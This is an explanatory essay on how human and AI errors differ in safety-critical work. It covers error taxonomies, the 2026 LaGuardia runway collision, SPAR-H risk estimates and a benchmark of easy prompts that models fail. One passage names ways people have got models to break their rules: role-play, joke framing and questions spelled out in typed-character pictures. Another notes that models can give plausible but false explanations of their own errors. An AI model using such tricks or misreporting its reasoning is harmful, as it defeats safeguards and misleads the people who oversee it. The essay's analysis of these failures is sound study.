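# How human and AI errors differ in safety-critical work, and who answers for them

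## What counts as an error, and what it means to answer for one

In safety-critical work, an error can kill or injure people, or disable a service they depend on. Air traffic controllers, surgeons, pharmacists, train drivers and the engineers who keep a hospital's computers running all do this kind of work. For most of its history, only people did it, with machines as their tools. AI systems now do parts of it themselves, such as driving taxis with nobody at the wheel, reading breast X-rays and renewing prescriptions. They also make errors, which raises the questions of whether their errors are the same kind as ours and who has to answer for them.

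The kind of error matters because safeguards are designed for particular kinds. Hospital staff mark the limb before an operation and count the instruments afterward. Casinos rotate their dealers because people start making mistakes when they repeat one task for too long. In *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, Schneier and Sanders (2025) give these examples and argue that such routines were developed for the ways people fail, while AI fails in other ways. If they are right, a hospital that replaces a pharmacist with a model will get less protection from its existing safeguards.

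The idea of safety-critical work assumes a human worker, as British railway law shows. Under the *Railways and Other Guided Transport Systems (Safety) Regulations 2006*, a task is safety-critical if it could significantly affect anyone's health or safety on the transport system. Such tasks include driving, signalling and coupling vehicles, as well as maintenance, unless a safety-critical worker supervises and checks it. Employers must, as far as is reasonably practicable, give this work only to people whom an assessor has found competent and fit, and keep anyone dangerously tired from doing it. Fitness means physical and mental fitness, which software does not have.

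*The role of AI in detecting and mitigating human errors* (Gursel, Madadi and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates that attribute to human error 75% of accidents in aviation, 70% in oil and gas, and 75 to 96% at sea. These figures deserve some suspicion because they depend on how error is defined, as the review acknowledges, and because after an accident an investigator can nearly always find someone who might have acted differently. OSHwiki, an encyclopedia from the EU's workplace safety agency, treats "human error" as a label that people attach after the fact.

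### Slips, lapses, mistakes and violations

The psychologist James Reason gave the field much of its vocabulary. The Institute of Medicine's *To Err is Human* (2000) takes its definition of error from him. A person errs when a planned series of thoughts or actions fails to achieve what they intended, and the failure is not due to chance. Under this definition, we cannot tell whether someone erred, or how, unless we know what they meant to do.

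A slip is an error in carrying out a correct plan. *Prescribing errors in a Brazilian teaching hospital* describes a junior doctor who confused nitroglycerin with nitroprusside, another drug that widens the blood vessels, because the two names were close together in the prescribing system's alphabetical list. A lapse is a forgotten step. Another doctor in the same hospital forgot to suspend a patient's clot-preventing drug before an operation, which delayed the surgery.

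In a mistake, the plan itself is wrong. *Prescribing errors by junior doctors* (Alanazi, Tully and Lewis, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who prescribes the regular dose of enoxaparin, a blood thinner, without considering the patient's kidney function. The doctor prescribes the dose they intended, but it is the wrong dose. A violation is a deliberate, though seldom malicious, departure from a rule. One doctor in the same study admitted to leaving the duration off antibiotic prescriptions when no colleague or reference book was within reach, knowing that the pharmacy would ring back.

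The mix of error types depends on the job. Alanazi and colleagues sorted 118 unsafe acts that junior doctors described in 47 interviews, and found that 67 were mistakes, 19 were slips and 19 were lapses. In *What causes medication administration errors in a mental health hospital?*, nurses described 16 slips and lapses of their own and only 5 mistakes. This difference is roughly what one would expect, since prescribing mostly involves making decisions, while handing out medicines is mostly a matter of carrying them out. Both sets contain only errors that people remembered and were willing to talk about, so they are a poor guide to true rates.

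Each type needs a different remedy. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, advises that training cannot eliminate slips and lapses, because highly practised people make them when a task no longer needs their full attention. Better equipment design helps more. Training helps prevent mistakes, while violations call for examining why the rule was hard to follow. Telling the types apart is harder than the definitions suggest. In *Integrating patient safety education into early medical education*, only 24% of the medical students recognised a wrongly recorded allergy as a slip before a training session, and 61% did so after it.

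Conditions such as workload, noise, time pressure and poor design, which specialists call performance-shaping factors, raise or lower the chance of error. For example, a nurse with more than five years' experience gave a patient co-codamol instead of codeine. The patient had taken co-codamol since arriving and had only just changed to codeine, and the nurse, who was busy, gave the old drug out of habit. Because such conditions recur, engineers can estimate a human error probability, the chance that a person gets a given task wrong under given conditions.

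### Layered defences

People will make errors, so hazardous industries try to make sure that a single error does no harm. In *Human error*, Reason (2000) pictured the safeguards as slices of Swiss cheese, one behind another. Some slices are equipment, such as alarms and automatic shutdowns, and others are people or procedures. Every slice has holes, and an accident happens only when the holes in many slices line up for a moment and let the hazard through.

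Reason traced the holes in a system's defences to active failures and latent conditions. Active failures are the slips, lapses, mistakes and violations of people in direct contact with the patient or the machine. Latent conditions are weaknesses, such as understaffing or an alarm that nobody trusts, that designers, managers and writers of procedures built into the system, sometimes years earlier.

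A case from the Institute of Medicine has both. A nurse who had joined the hospital a few weeks earlier set up three drug pumps for heart surgery, one of them a slightly unfamiliar model. The anaesthetist usually checked the pumps, but came late from another operation and only glanced at them. During the surgery one pump let its drug flow freely into the patient, who recovered from the overdose. By the time a hospital committee took up the case two weeks later, staff had thrown away the tubing, and the pump worked perfectly when tested. The anaesthetist blamed the way the nurse had fitted the tubing, and the nurse blamed the anaesthetist's check. Neither knew whether a pump could have a mechanism to prevent free flow, and the committee never established the cause.

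Suppose a system has three layers of checks, and each misses one error in a hundred. If they miss errors independently, only one error in a million gets past all three. If they all miss the same errors, one in a hundred gets through, and the second and third checks add nothing. The value of a layer therefore depends as much on how differently it fails from the others as on how rarely it fails. *Hot cheese* reports a common criticism that the Swiss cheese model is too simple and too static. Reason did write that the holes keep opening, shutting and moving, so the criticism that the model is static applies more to the drawing than to the text. But the drawing doesn't show whether two slices have their holes in the same place, which becomes a pressing question when one of the slices is a computer model.

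### How a trained model errs

Reason's definition requires an intention, and it is doubtful whether a model has one. Other definitions avoid this problem. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, calls a harmful output a "mistake" if the system did not know that it would lead to harm the developer did not intend. This use of the word is broader than Reason's, and the relevant intention is the developer's. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) defines an AI system's "cognitive error" as an observable flaw in the system's outputs or actions, without assuming a human-like mind. In both cases people set the standard, and an AI error is an output that fails the task they gave the system.

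A trained model is a very large mathematical function. During training, a program adjusts the function's internal numbers, called weights, until the outputs that the trainers want get high scores. The weights then stay fixed until the developer releases a new version. A model that reads X-rays turns an image into a score for suspicion of cancer. A language model turns a text into a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next.

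Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a toy case. A customer has written "refund order please", and the model has four possible next steps: look up the order, escalate the case, ask for clarification or deny the request. Their scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

Here z(i) is the score of option i, the sum runs over all the options, and T is a setting called temperature. With T at 1, the probabilities are about 64%, 20%, 14% and 2%. The software can take the top option every time, but more often it draws at random according to the probabilities, so about 36 tries in 100 will begin with something other than looking up the order. A lower temperature makes the top option more likely (87% at T = 0.5), and a higher one makes it less likely (45% at T = 2).

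The model adds each token it generates to the text, then runs the whole calculation again to produce the next one. An early difference can therefore grow, which is the main reason the same question can get two different answers. In a system that takes actions, a different word may lead to a different database query and, some steps later, a different decision about a refund.

Switching off the random draw does not fully remove the variation. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition affects the last digits, and busy servers change that order depending on which other requests they are processing. As *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains, this is enough to swap the top two options when their scores nearly tie. The result does repeat when the weights, input and numerical conditions are all the same. An investigator who wants to reproduce an AI error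 therefore needs a record of all three, and of any outside data the system looked up.

Copies of a model raise a different problem from repeated tries. Every copy has the same weights, so a defect in one is a shared fault, present in all of them. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) credits Kleinberg and Raghavan with the formal version of this worry, in which institutions that all use one model make perfectly correlated errors. If outputs are sampled randomly, the copies won't always fail together, but they will all have the same odds of failing in the same situation. Buying a second model from another company helps less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that, on one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across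 Language Models* (2026) discusses what this means for layered defences, which rely on parts that fail under different conditions.

People's errors are less independent of one another than this contrast implies. Reason observed that the same circumstances provoke similar errors regardless of who is involved, and the alphabetical list that led the Brazilian doctor to err could do the same to any doctor who uses that system. Still, some doctors will notice the problem and warn the rest. A model with fixed weights keeps making the same error until its developer intervenes, though one good fix then reaches every copy.

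### Four claims about the difference

Schneier and Sanders make four claims about how human and AI errors differ. They wrote about the language models of January 2025, which have changed a great deal since, and they conceded more than their title suggests.

They hold that human errors cluster at the edge of a person's knowledge and AI errors do not. Most of us fail at calculus, and someone who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong too. They suggest that a model might be as likely to make a calculus mistake as to claim that cabbages eat goats. If that is true, we can't license a model the way we license doctors, by testing them on hard cases and trusting them with easy ones.

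Later evidence counts against the strong form of this. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), people scored 82.5% on the puzzles that the model DeepSeek-R1 got right and 47.8%, worse than guessing, on those it got wrong. The puzzles that were hard for the model were mostly hard for people too. But the study covered 160 puzzles of one type. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) found that people and models had different weaknesses across types of task. The two findings are compatible, but the second is the greater concern for safety because a real job mixes many types of task.

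The claim that human errors rise with fatigue and distraction is the safest of the four, at least on the human side. ORR's *Rail regulator publishes updated staff fatigue guidance* says tiredness makes railway staff less vigilant, slower to react, and more prone to mistakes and lapses of attention. A model applies the same computation to its thousandth case of the night as to its first. Schneier and Sanders point out that this permits a safeguard no human would put up with: asking the same question repeatedly in slightly different words and combining the answers. They also concede that some models seem to get distracted in the middle of long documents and retrieve facts better from the beginning and the end. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* adds that a model may succeed at a task in English and fail at it in another language. So models probably have performance-shaping factors of their own,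 though a supervisor who can see that a colleague is tired has no similar feel for which document is too long for a model.

*AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* also claims that people often know when they are ignorant, whereas a language model is just as confident when it is completely wrong as when it is right. Someone who is bad at calculus, for example, tends to answer "I don't know". The model's confidence when wrong is at least possible because it ranks the next words by probability, and nothing in that step alone forces the wording to become hesitant when the content is false.

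The human half of this claim is weaker than it looks. HSE describes a mistake as doing the wrong thing in the belief that it is right, and *Tackling medication errors* lists overconfidence as a common precursor to error. A doctor who writes the regular enoxaparin dose out of habit has no doubt to express. The doctor who left the antibiotic duration blank did know the limits of their knowledge. Leaving it blank was a violation, but it alerted the pharmacist, who phoned. A model that had filled in a plausible number of days would have followed the rule and given the pharmacist no reason to call.

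The last claim is that human errors are intelligible and AI errors are strange. The essay concedes more here than anywhere else. A small change in wording can completely change a model's answer, but the wording of an opinion poll can do the same to people's answers. Models guess familiar place names when the right answer is an obscure one, much as people give the first answer that comes to mind. Some tricks that get a model to break its rules, such as posing as someone else or passing the request off as a joke, would also work on people. But models have also answered dangerous questions because someone spelled them out in pictures made of typed characters, which would not work on a person.

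Newer experiments make human and AI errors look slightly more alike. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) found that people and models both change their answers when the same problem is framed differently. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) found that language models' errors fell into categories in much the same proportions as human errors, although the order of the material affected models less consistently. Whether an error seems strange depends partly on who is judging, so the judgment needs a test that others can apply. A reasonable test is whether a competent colleague who knows the circumstances can see how the error came about. Asking the model is not enough because, as Schneier and Sanders warn, it can produce a plausible but false explanation.

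### Four ways to answer for an error

Accountability for an error has four separate parts: explaining what happened and why, compensating the people harmed, facing sanctions (such as dismissal, a fine or the loss of a licence), and correcting whatever caused the error so that it does not happen again. A legal duty to pay compensation is called liability, and it can exist without any fault.

People often assume that sanctioning someone for an error fixes the problem. The Institute of Medicine remarks that after the overdose in the operating room, a typical hospital would have retrained the nurse. The design of the pumps, the crowded schedule and the lack of a shared checklist would not have changed, and drugs would probably have flowed freely again. Reason argued that the habit persists because blaming a person is emotionally satisfying and because it suits managers to separate what an employee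 did from what the institution did. Yet he cites an estimate that about 90% of quality lapses in aviation maintenance were blameless.

Sanctions can also hinder explanations, because staff who expect punishment stop reporting errors. This is the argument for a just culture, which spares people who make honest errors but still punishes recklessness. Compensation can also leave errors unexplained, since an insurer can pay a family in full without anyone finding out what went wrong.

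An invented example shows that the four don't always go together. A hospital uses a program that drafts prescriptions for patients going home. A software company built the program on a language model that it rents from an AI developer. The program drafts a prescription for a patient with arthritis to take methotrexate every day. Arthritis patients take this drug once a week, and a daily dose can kill. A pharmacist near the end of a double shift approves the draft along with two hundred others, and the patient becomes gravely ill.

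The software company has to explain the error, because only it has the record of what went into the model and what came out. The hospital pays the compensation, because it treated the patient and employs the pharmacist. The pharmacist's professional body imposes the sanction, a suspension, on the pharmacist. The AI developer has to correct the model, because nobody else can change the weights, and until it does, every other hospital with the same program runs the same risk. Meanwhile, the software company could add a filter for daily methotrexate, and the hospital could shorten its shifts. Because all three can correct something, each may wait for the others to act.

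If a junior doctor had written the same prescription by hand, the hospital would still have paid, and it would still have had shifts and forms to fix. But the doctor could have explained the error and would have faced the sanction for it, and the patient's family could have questioned the doctor. In the invented case, the pharmacist can explain only why the check failed. Withdrawing the program would protect the next patient but punish nobody. Cases like this can create what philosophers call a responsibility gap, in which a machine causes harm and no person seems to deserve blame.

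## The LaGuardia runway collision of 2026: a controller's error

Late on 22 March 2026, an air traffic controller at New York's LaGuardia Airport told a fire truck to cross a runway on which a passenger jet was about to land. The jet struck the truck, and both of its pilots died. No AI system was involved, so the collision is a useful example of human error to compare with AI failures. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the collision from tracking data, video, and radio and cockpit recordings. It published its first account a month later in the *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2026) and has not yet named a probable cause.

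### The last two minutes

Two controllers were working in the tower. The local controller, who had about 18 years' experience, handled the runways and aircraft landing and taking off. His colleague directed traffic on the taxiways and was in charge of the shift. Funk (2026), in *NTSB says firefighter heard 'stop, stop' before LaGuardia collision*, reports that delays had pushed the number of flights after 10 p.m. to more than double the number scheduled. At 23:31 a United Airlines jet that had abandoned two take-offs declared an emergency because of a smell in the cabin. While his colleague coordinated the response, the local controller took over the radio for both jobs and transmitted on two frequencies.

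At 23:35:07 the controller cleared the Air Canada jet, a CRJ-900 arriving from Montreal with 72 passengers and four crew, to land on runway 4. Seven emergency vehicles left the fire station 21 seconds later. They had to cross the same runway at taxiway D to reach the United jet. One vehicle called the tower at 23:35:47, but another transmission on the same frequency drowned it out. It called again at 23:36:21, and the controller answered at 23:36:44, almost a minute after the first call.

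| Time | Air Canada jet | Fire truck ("Truck 1") | Radio and warning lights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23:36:44 | 1.5 nautical miles from taxiway D, 400 ft up | Moves to the front of the convoy | Controller asks which vehicle needs to cross |
| 23:36:51 | 1.2 nautical miles away, 287 ft up | Waits 460 ft from the runway | Red lights come on at the crossing |
| 23:37:04 | 4,400 ft away, 130 ft up | Still waiting | Controller clears "Truck 1 and company" to cross |
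| 23:37:07 | 3,700 ft away, 87 ft up | Starts to move | Truck crew repeats the clearance back |
| 23:37:12 | 2,550 ft away, 30 ft up | Speeds up past 11 mph | Controller instructs another aircraft, then tells Truck 1 to stop |
| 23:37:17 | Main wheels touch down 1,450 ft away | Crosses the line where vehicles must wait, at 24 mph | |
| 23:37:20 | Brakes and reverses thrust | Just over 100 ft from the runway, at 29 mph | Controller tells Truck 1 to stop again |
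| 23:37:21 | | | Red lights go out |
| 23:37:22 | 400 ft away, at 106 knots | Enters the runway at 30 mph | |
| About 23:37:24 | Hits the truck at roughly 90 knots (104 mph) | Turns left just before impact | |

AIN's *ASDE-X Runway Safety System Failed To Alert in LaGuardia CRJ Collision* (2026), a trade publication's account of an NTSB briefing, gives a more exact time for the first "stop" call. The call came nine seconds before the cockpit recording ended, which puts it about 11 seconds after the controller cleared the truck.

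The captain, Antoine Forest, and the first officer, Mackenzie Gunther, died. Another 39 people went to hospital, six of them with serious injuries. The impact threw one flight attendant, still strapped into her seat, onto the tarmac, and she survived. Most of the damage was forward of the first passenger row, and passengers climbed out through the exits over the wings. It was LaGuardia's first fatal crash in 34 years.

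### The defences that failed

Airports have layered defences against a wrong clearance, and several failed that night. One was ASDE-X, a surveillance system that shows controllers what is moving on the ground and sounds an alarm when it predicts a conflict. It combines radar with signals from transponders, which broadcast the identity and position of an aircraft or vehicle. None of the seven emergency vehicles had a transponder. They were waiting so close together that their radar echoes kept merging and separating, and the display showed two targets instead of seven. Without a reliable track for Truck 1, the system predicted no conflict and gave no alert.

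The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation and runs its air traffic control, had for 15 years advised airports to fit transponders to their fire trucks without requiring it, according to The New York Times (2026). In Reason's terms, the fire truck's missing transponder was a latent condition, and the controller's clearance was the active failure that exposed it.

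The red lights on the taxiway did work. ASDE-X switches them on when an aircraft approaches to land, which requires tracking only the aircraft. They came on 13 seconds before the controller cleared the truck and went out about three seconds before the collision, as designed. The truck drove towards the runway while they were red. McMichael, Sweeney and colleagues (2026), in *Runway warning lights were functioning before deadly LaGuardia Airport collision*, point out that the NTSB has not explained why. One possible reason is that the crew had just received permission from a controller and trusted it over the lights. If so, the controller's error also made the crew less likely to obey the lights that should have stopped them, and the two safeguards were less independent than they looked.

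The truck also carried a tablet that showed nearby traffic and could warn the crew that they were approaching a runway, but it could not warn them of a collision.

The radio was the remaining way to stop the truck. The controller had just told a Frontier Airlines aircraft to hold its position. KSL's *2 air traffic controllers left work early the night of crash* quotes his next words as "Stop, stop, stop, stop, stop, Truck One, stop, stop, stop!" He said "stop" five times before naming the truck. The firefighter who operated the truck's water turret told investigators that he heard "stop" without knowing whom it was for. By the time he heard "Truck 1" and understood, the truck was already on the runway. The driver of another vehicle in the convoy saw the jet and also called "stop" over the radio, and none of the vehicles behind Truck 1 followed it across.

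In principle, the jet's pilots could also have caught the error, because their cockpit recorder picked up the request from the truck and the controller's permission. But they were then little more than 100 feet above the ground and about to land, and the NTSB has not said whether they took in what they heard.

### Which type of error it was

The controller's clearance for the truck to cross was an error by Reason's definition because he plainly did not intend a collision. A lapse fits best, since he had cleared the jet to land just under two minutes earlier and seems to have forgotten it. The main alternative is a mistake, in which he remembered the jet but judged that the truck had time to cross. That is hard to believe because the jet was about 20 seconds from the crossing, the permission covered a convoy of seven vehicles, and he tried to withdraw it within seconds, with no alarm to prompt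 him.

The Air Canada jet was second in line to land when the tower cleared it, and another aircraft touched down on runway 4 ahead of it. The controller may instead have mistaken that aircraft for the Air Canada jet, in which case he acted sensibly on a false belief. The preliminary report summarises interviews with firefighters and a flight attendant but none with the controllers, so this remains open, though investigators can at least ask him.

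The truck crew's actions are equally hard to classify. Driving past the red lights was a violation if the crew knowingly ignored them, but a mistake if they thought a controller's permission overrode the lights. They may also not have noticed the lights.

### Estimating the risk in advance

Errors like this are common enough to study. *‘I messed up’* (Lichtenberg, Offenhartz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the FAA counted 1,636 runway incursions in the year before the collision. A runway incursion is a case in which an aircraft, vehicle or person is on a runway when it should not be. Specialists estimate how much conditions such as stress and workload raise the odds of an error, though nobody could have predicted which controller would err on which night.

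One of their methods is SPAR-H, short for Standardized Plant Analysis Risk-Human Reliability Analysis. Its developers released it in 1995 for use in nuclear power. The analyst first decides whether a task is mainly diagnosis (working out what is going on and what to do) or action (doing it). The method assumes that, under ordinary conditions, people get a diagnosis wrong once in 100 tries and an action wrong once in 1,000 (Boring and Blackman, 2007, *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers*).

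The analyst then rates eight performance-shaping factors: available time, stress, complexity, experience and training, procedures, the design of the equipment, fitness for duty, and how well the crew works together. Each rating has a multiplier, which is 1 for ordinary conditions, more than 1 for worse ones and sometimes less than 1 for better ones. The human error probability is the product:

human error probability = base probability × multiplier 1 × multiplier 2 × … × multiplier 8

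Suppose that clearing a vehicle to cross counts as an action, and that the emergency doubled the risk once through stress and once through complexity. The other six factors are ordinary and drop out:

0.001 × 2 × 2 = 0.004

The chance of error has risen from one in 1,000 to one in 250. The multipliers are illustrative, and nobody measured them in a control tower. Under guidance from the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, the analyst next adjusts the result for dependence, meaning that one error can make the next more likely, and then applies a minimum value.

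Small choices change the estimate considerably. Deciding whether a runway is free looks more like diagnosis than action, and using the base of 0.01 for diagnosis with the same multipliers gives 0.04, or one error in 25. The 1995 version halved the risk for experienced, well-trained staff, so allowing for the controller's 18 years in the job would lower the original figure to 0.002.

The origins of the numbers raise deeper doubts. Many come from an older nuclear method called THERP, and the developers used expert judgement where THERP provided none. The multipliers for better-than-ordinary conditions have no direct link to data. The base figure for diagnosis applies to a control-room crew with 30 minutes to work out what has gone wrong, whereas the LaGuardia controller answered the truck's request in about five seconds.

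Multiplying the factors is also questionable. Boring and Blackman acknowledge that the factors may not be independent and that their effects may not multiply in reality. The 1995 version treated stress, complexity and workload as a single factor, which later versions split into three. An emergency on the airfield raises both stress and complexity, so the two 2s in the example may count the same trouble twice. *Impact of Correlation between Performance Shaping Factors on Their Multipliers* (Takao, Takeda and Kitada, 2022) examines this problem. Multiplication can also produce impossible probabilities. In the 1995 tables, the multiplier is 25 for a person unfit for duty and 10 for a badly coordinated crew, so the probability of a wrong diagnosis by such a person in such a crew would be 0.01 × 25 × 10, or 2.5. Analysts have to cap or correct results above 1.

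Newer methods have not settled the matter. The NRC now also has IDHEAS-ECA, which divides a task into detection, understanding, decision-making, action and coordination between teams. The regulator has since paid a national laboratory, PNNL, to examine whether the way this method combines its factors has a sound technical basis.

SPAR-H is still useful for comparing conditions, even though its figures shouldn't be treated as exact. A manager who believed that an emergency makes a lone radio controller even twice as likely to err would have reason to keep another person in the tower, or to stop vehicles from crossing active runways until the emergency was over. The manager could justify either measure without knowing whether the true probability of error is 0.002 or 0.04.

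### Who has answered for it

Eighteen minutes after the collision, the controller spoke by radio to a Frontier pilot who had watched it happen. "We were dealing with an emergency earlier," the controller said. "I messed up." The pilot told him he had done the best he could.

He admitted the error frankly but did not say whether he had forgotten the jet, misjudged the gap or confused two aircraft. The NTSB is responsible for finding out, and planned to start interviewing him two days after the crash. The FAA, the controllers' union and the port authority that runs the airport are taking part in the investigation. They know the most about the tower, but they also have the most to lose from the findings. The NTSB expects them not to comment publicly until it has finished. Its final report will probably appear in 2027.

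Employers and regulators began making fixes sooner. In May the FAA (2026) announced it would spend $16.5 million on transponders for about 1,900 of its own airport vehicles, a plan it had sped up because of the collision. It reminded airports that they could use federal grants to do the same, but did not require them to. The port authority has decided to install transponders on its fire trucks and other airfield vehicles, according to CBS News' *Deadly LaGuardia Airport crash investigation prompts Port Authority to install transponders*.

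In August, news organisations reported that the FAA was moving to dismiss two other controllers, who had left the tower about an hour before their shifts ended on the night of the collision. According to Travelweek's *Air traffic controllers left work an hour early*, an unnamed official told the Associated Press that their shifts ran past the time of the crash and that they could have provided crucial backup. The transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, called their early departure timecard fraud. The union said only that it was discussing the allegations with the FAA.

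It is still unknown whether their absence mattered. The NTSB found that two controllers were the normal staffing for the midnight shift, but the tower would have had four if the evening shift's staff had still been there. Ryan (2026) stresses in *FAA Moves To Fire LaGuardia Controllers* that the disciplinary action does not establish that leaving early contributed to the accident. The FAA can discipline controllers for leaving early whatever the NTSB concludes, but the public is likely to assume that two dismissals after a fatal crash mean the cause has been found.

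### Just culture and the substitution test

The FAA's move roughly follows the distinction that a just culture makes between honest errors and recklessness. A controller who forgets a jet under pressure has made an honest error, but going home an hour early is a deliberate choice. A similar rule in European Union law on reporting aviation incidents protects staff whose actions were in keeping with their training and experience, but not in cases of gross negligence or wilful violations.

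Reason recommended a substitution test, which he credited to Neil Johnston, to help employers decide whether someone deserves blame for an error. The employer imagines replacing the person with a colleague of similar training and experience, who knows only what the person knew at the time. If the colleague would probably have done the same, blame is inappropriate. Punishment would also achieve little, because a replacement would be just as likely to err.

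Taken literally, this test is too harsh on rare errors. If the chance of a wrong clearance that night was one in 250, 249 out of 250 colleagues would have got it right and the controller would fail the test. So would almost anyone who ever had a lapse. Reason also suggested a better version, which is to ask colleagues whether they could be sure they would not have made the same error in the same circumstances. This is a question about risk, and few honest controllers could say yes after picturing themselves on two frequencies during an emergency, with twice the scheduled traffic. The Frontier pilot's reply was an informal answer of this kind, though it did not come from a controller.

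The test works less well for the two who left early, because it does not separate reasonable acts from common ones. Retired officials told the Associated Press that controllers all over the country go home early when a required break falls at the end of a shift, a custom known as an "early shove". A comparable colleague might well have done the same, so the pair could pass the test even though they knowingly broke a rule. Tom Lintner, a former LaGuardia controller who later oversaw the FAA's air traffic investigations, saw early departures repeatedly during his career and still thinks they are wrong. He may be right, but dismissing two people for a national habit will not do much about the schedules that encourage it. The FAA hopes to change those schedules in its next contract with the union.

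### The problem of hindsight

The FAA might not have pursued the pair if the jet had landed safely. The safety researchers Sidney Dekker and David Woods go much further, arguing that "human error" is a judgement people make after an accident, once they know how it ended, and that it explains nothing by itself. Psychologists call the distortion that comes from knowing the outcome hindsight bias. In experiments in the 1970s, Baruch Fischhoff found that people who knew the outcome of a historical episode rated that outcome as more likely than people who did not, and were largely unaware that this knowledge had influenced them.

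The NTSB's timeline can distort a reader's judgment in the same way. It gives the jet's height and distance beside each radio call, which makes the danger obvious. The controller had no such timeline. He had other aircraft to direct, a convoy in a hurry, and a display that showed two of its seven vehicles. Dekker and Woods would ask why the clearance made sense to him at that moment. The answer probably involves workload, staffing and shared frequencies, all of which an employer can change. An inquiry that stops at "controller error" may never examine them. At a briefing two days after the crash, the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, similarly cautioned against blaming it on a distracted controller. She said her agency hardly ever sees a major accident caused by a single failure, AIN reported.

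Early judgements can also rest on wrong facts. Lichtenberg and colleagues quoted a former FAA air traffic chief who thought an alarm on the tower recordings was probably the collision warning. If he had been right, the controller would have appeared to ignore it. The FAA later reviewed data from the collision warning system and found that the system had given no warning.

The objection goes too far if it denies that there was an error. The controller tried to stop the truck before the collision, so he judged his own clearance to be wrong before he knew the outcome. The rule he had broken, that nothing may cross in front of a landing aircraft, is far older than the accident, and nobody could train or license controllers without rules like it. Hindsight misleads people when they go from saying that the clearance was wrong to saying that a careful controller would never have given it.

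Managers and regulators, like controllers, should not be judged by hindsight. After two deaths, it seems obvious that the FAA should have required airports to put transponders on their fire trucks, but it may have seemed much less obvious beforehand. The FAA's own record weakens this defence, because it had been recommending transponders for 15 years. It understood the danger well enough to warn airports about it, but left the decision to them.

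## The Humanity's First Exam benchmark: do AI models fail where people fail?

Leading AI models can do advanced mathematics yet make errors like miscounting coffee mugs, which are harder to understand than a controller forgetting a jet in an emergency. In November 2026, a team from Google DeepMind and Google Cloud published a benchmark, or standard test, to measure how often models make such errors. *Humanity's First Exam* consists of 544 prompts that most people can answer in a minute or two. One shows a picture of mugs and asks how many of those at the front aren't steaming. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

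### How the test works

The prompts come in 136 families of four, each with a seed prompt and three variants that test the same skill but change surface details, such as the names or the layout of the picture. Other prompts in the neon sign family, for example, require naming the colour of every vowel in a phrase, or of the second consonant of each word on a whiteboard.

The team began with AI mistakes shared on social media, then wrote new prompts to test the same abilities. It kept a prompt only if at least one model from a small panel got it wrong at least once. Four people answered each seed on their own, with pen and paper but no calculator or internet, and the team dropped a family if fewer than three of them got its seed right. An audit for ambiguous wording, wrong reference answers and similar faults removed another 115 families. On the remaining seeds, the human raters were right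 90.8% of the time.

Because of this selection, the scores measure how models do on easy tasks that at least one model had already failed, not how often models err on ordinary questions. The team did not tailor the prompts to most of the models it ranked, though, since 16 of the 18 came out after it had finished collecting the prompts.

Each model got six tries at every prompt. The usual score, pass@1, is the share of tries that are right. To measure reliability the team used pass^k, the probability that a model gets a task right on all of k attempts. With k set to 4 and six tries to draw from, the formula is:

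pass^4 = C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

Here c is the number of right answers among the six, and C(c, 4) is the number of ways to pick four of them. A model scores 1 with six right answers, 5/15 (one third) with five, 1/15 with four, and 0 with three or fewer. Family pass^4 multiplies the scores of the four prompts in a family, which gives the chance that all 16 draws are right. A model that gets one of its 24 tries in a family wrong has a pass@1 of 95.8% there but a family pass^4 of only 33%.

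| Model | pass@1 | pass^4 | Family pass^4 if failures were unrelated | Family pass^4 observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 97.8% | 97.5% | 90.4% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 97.3% | 95.8% | 84.2% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 96.8% | 95.6% | 83.5% | 85.8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 95.6% | 93.8% | 77.4% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 93.4% | 91.5% | 70.1% | 73.7% |
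| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 91.2% | 87.8% | 59.4% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite (Google) | 68.7% | 52.6% | 7.7% | 18.6% |

Claude Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on single tries and by 29.4 points on whole families. Some of that gap comes from refusals, which the team counted as failures. Counting them as right answers would raise Opus 5.5 from 63.0% to 67.4%. In safety-critical work, a refusal is usually better than a wrong answer because somebody notices it.

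A program that drafts prescriptions might write far more than sixteen in a day, so requiring sixteen right answers in a row may not be too strict. People might not meet that standard either. A rater who is right 90.8% of the time and makes errors at random would get four different prompts in a row right only 68% of the time. The team never gave its raters the variants or asked them the same question twice, so there is no human score to compare with the models' family pass^4. On single tries, 12 of the 18 models did better than the raters' 90.8%. This comparison is rough, since the models also answered the variants, but it suggests that the best models now make fewer errors than people even on prompts chosen to make models fail.

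### Failing one prompt and passing its twin

If a pupil gets one long division wrong, a teacher expects trouble with the next one. The benchmark tests whether models fail in this way. Gemini 4 Carbon's average pass^4 on single prompts is 93.8%. If its failures on the four prompts in a family had nothing to do with each other, its family score would be

0.938 × 0.938 × 0.938 × 0.938 = 0.774

or 77.4%. If it always failed all four prompts together or none of them, its family score would be close to 93.8%. The observed score is 80.5%, much nearer to the figure for unrelated failures. The other leading models show the same pattern. Among the top 12, between 61% and 85% of the families with any wrong answer had errors on just one prompt, and the model got the other three right on all six tries.

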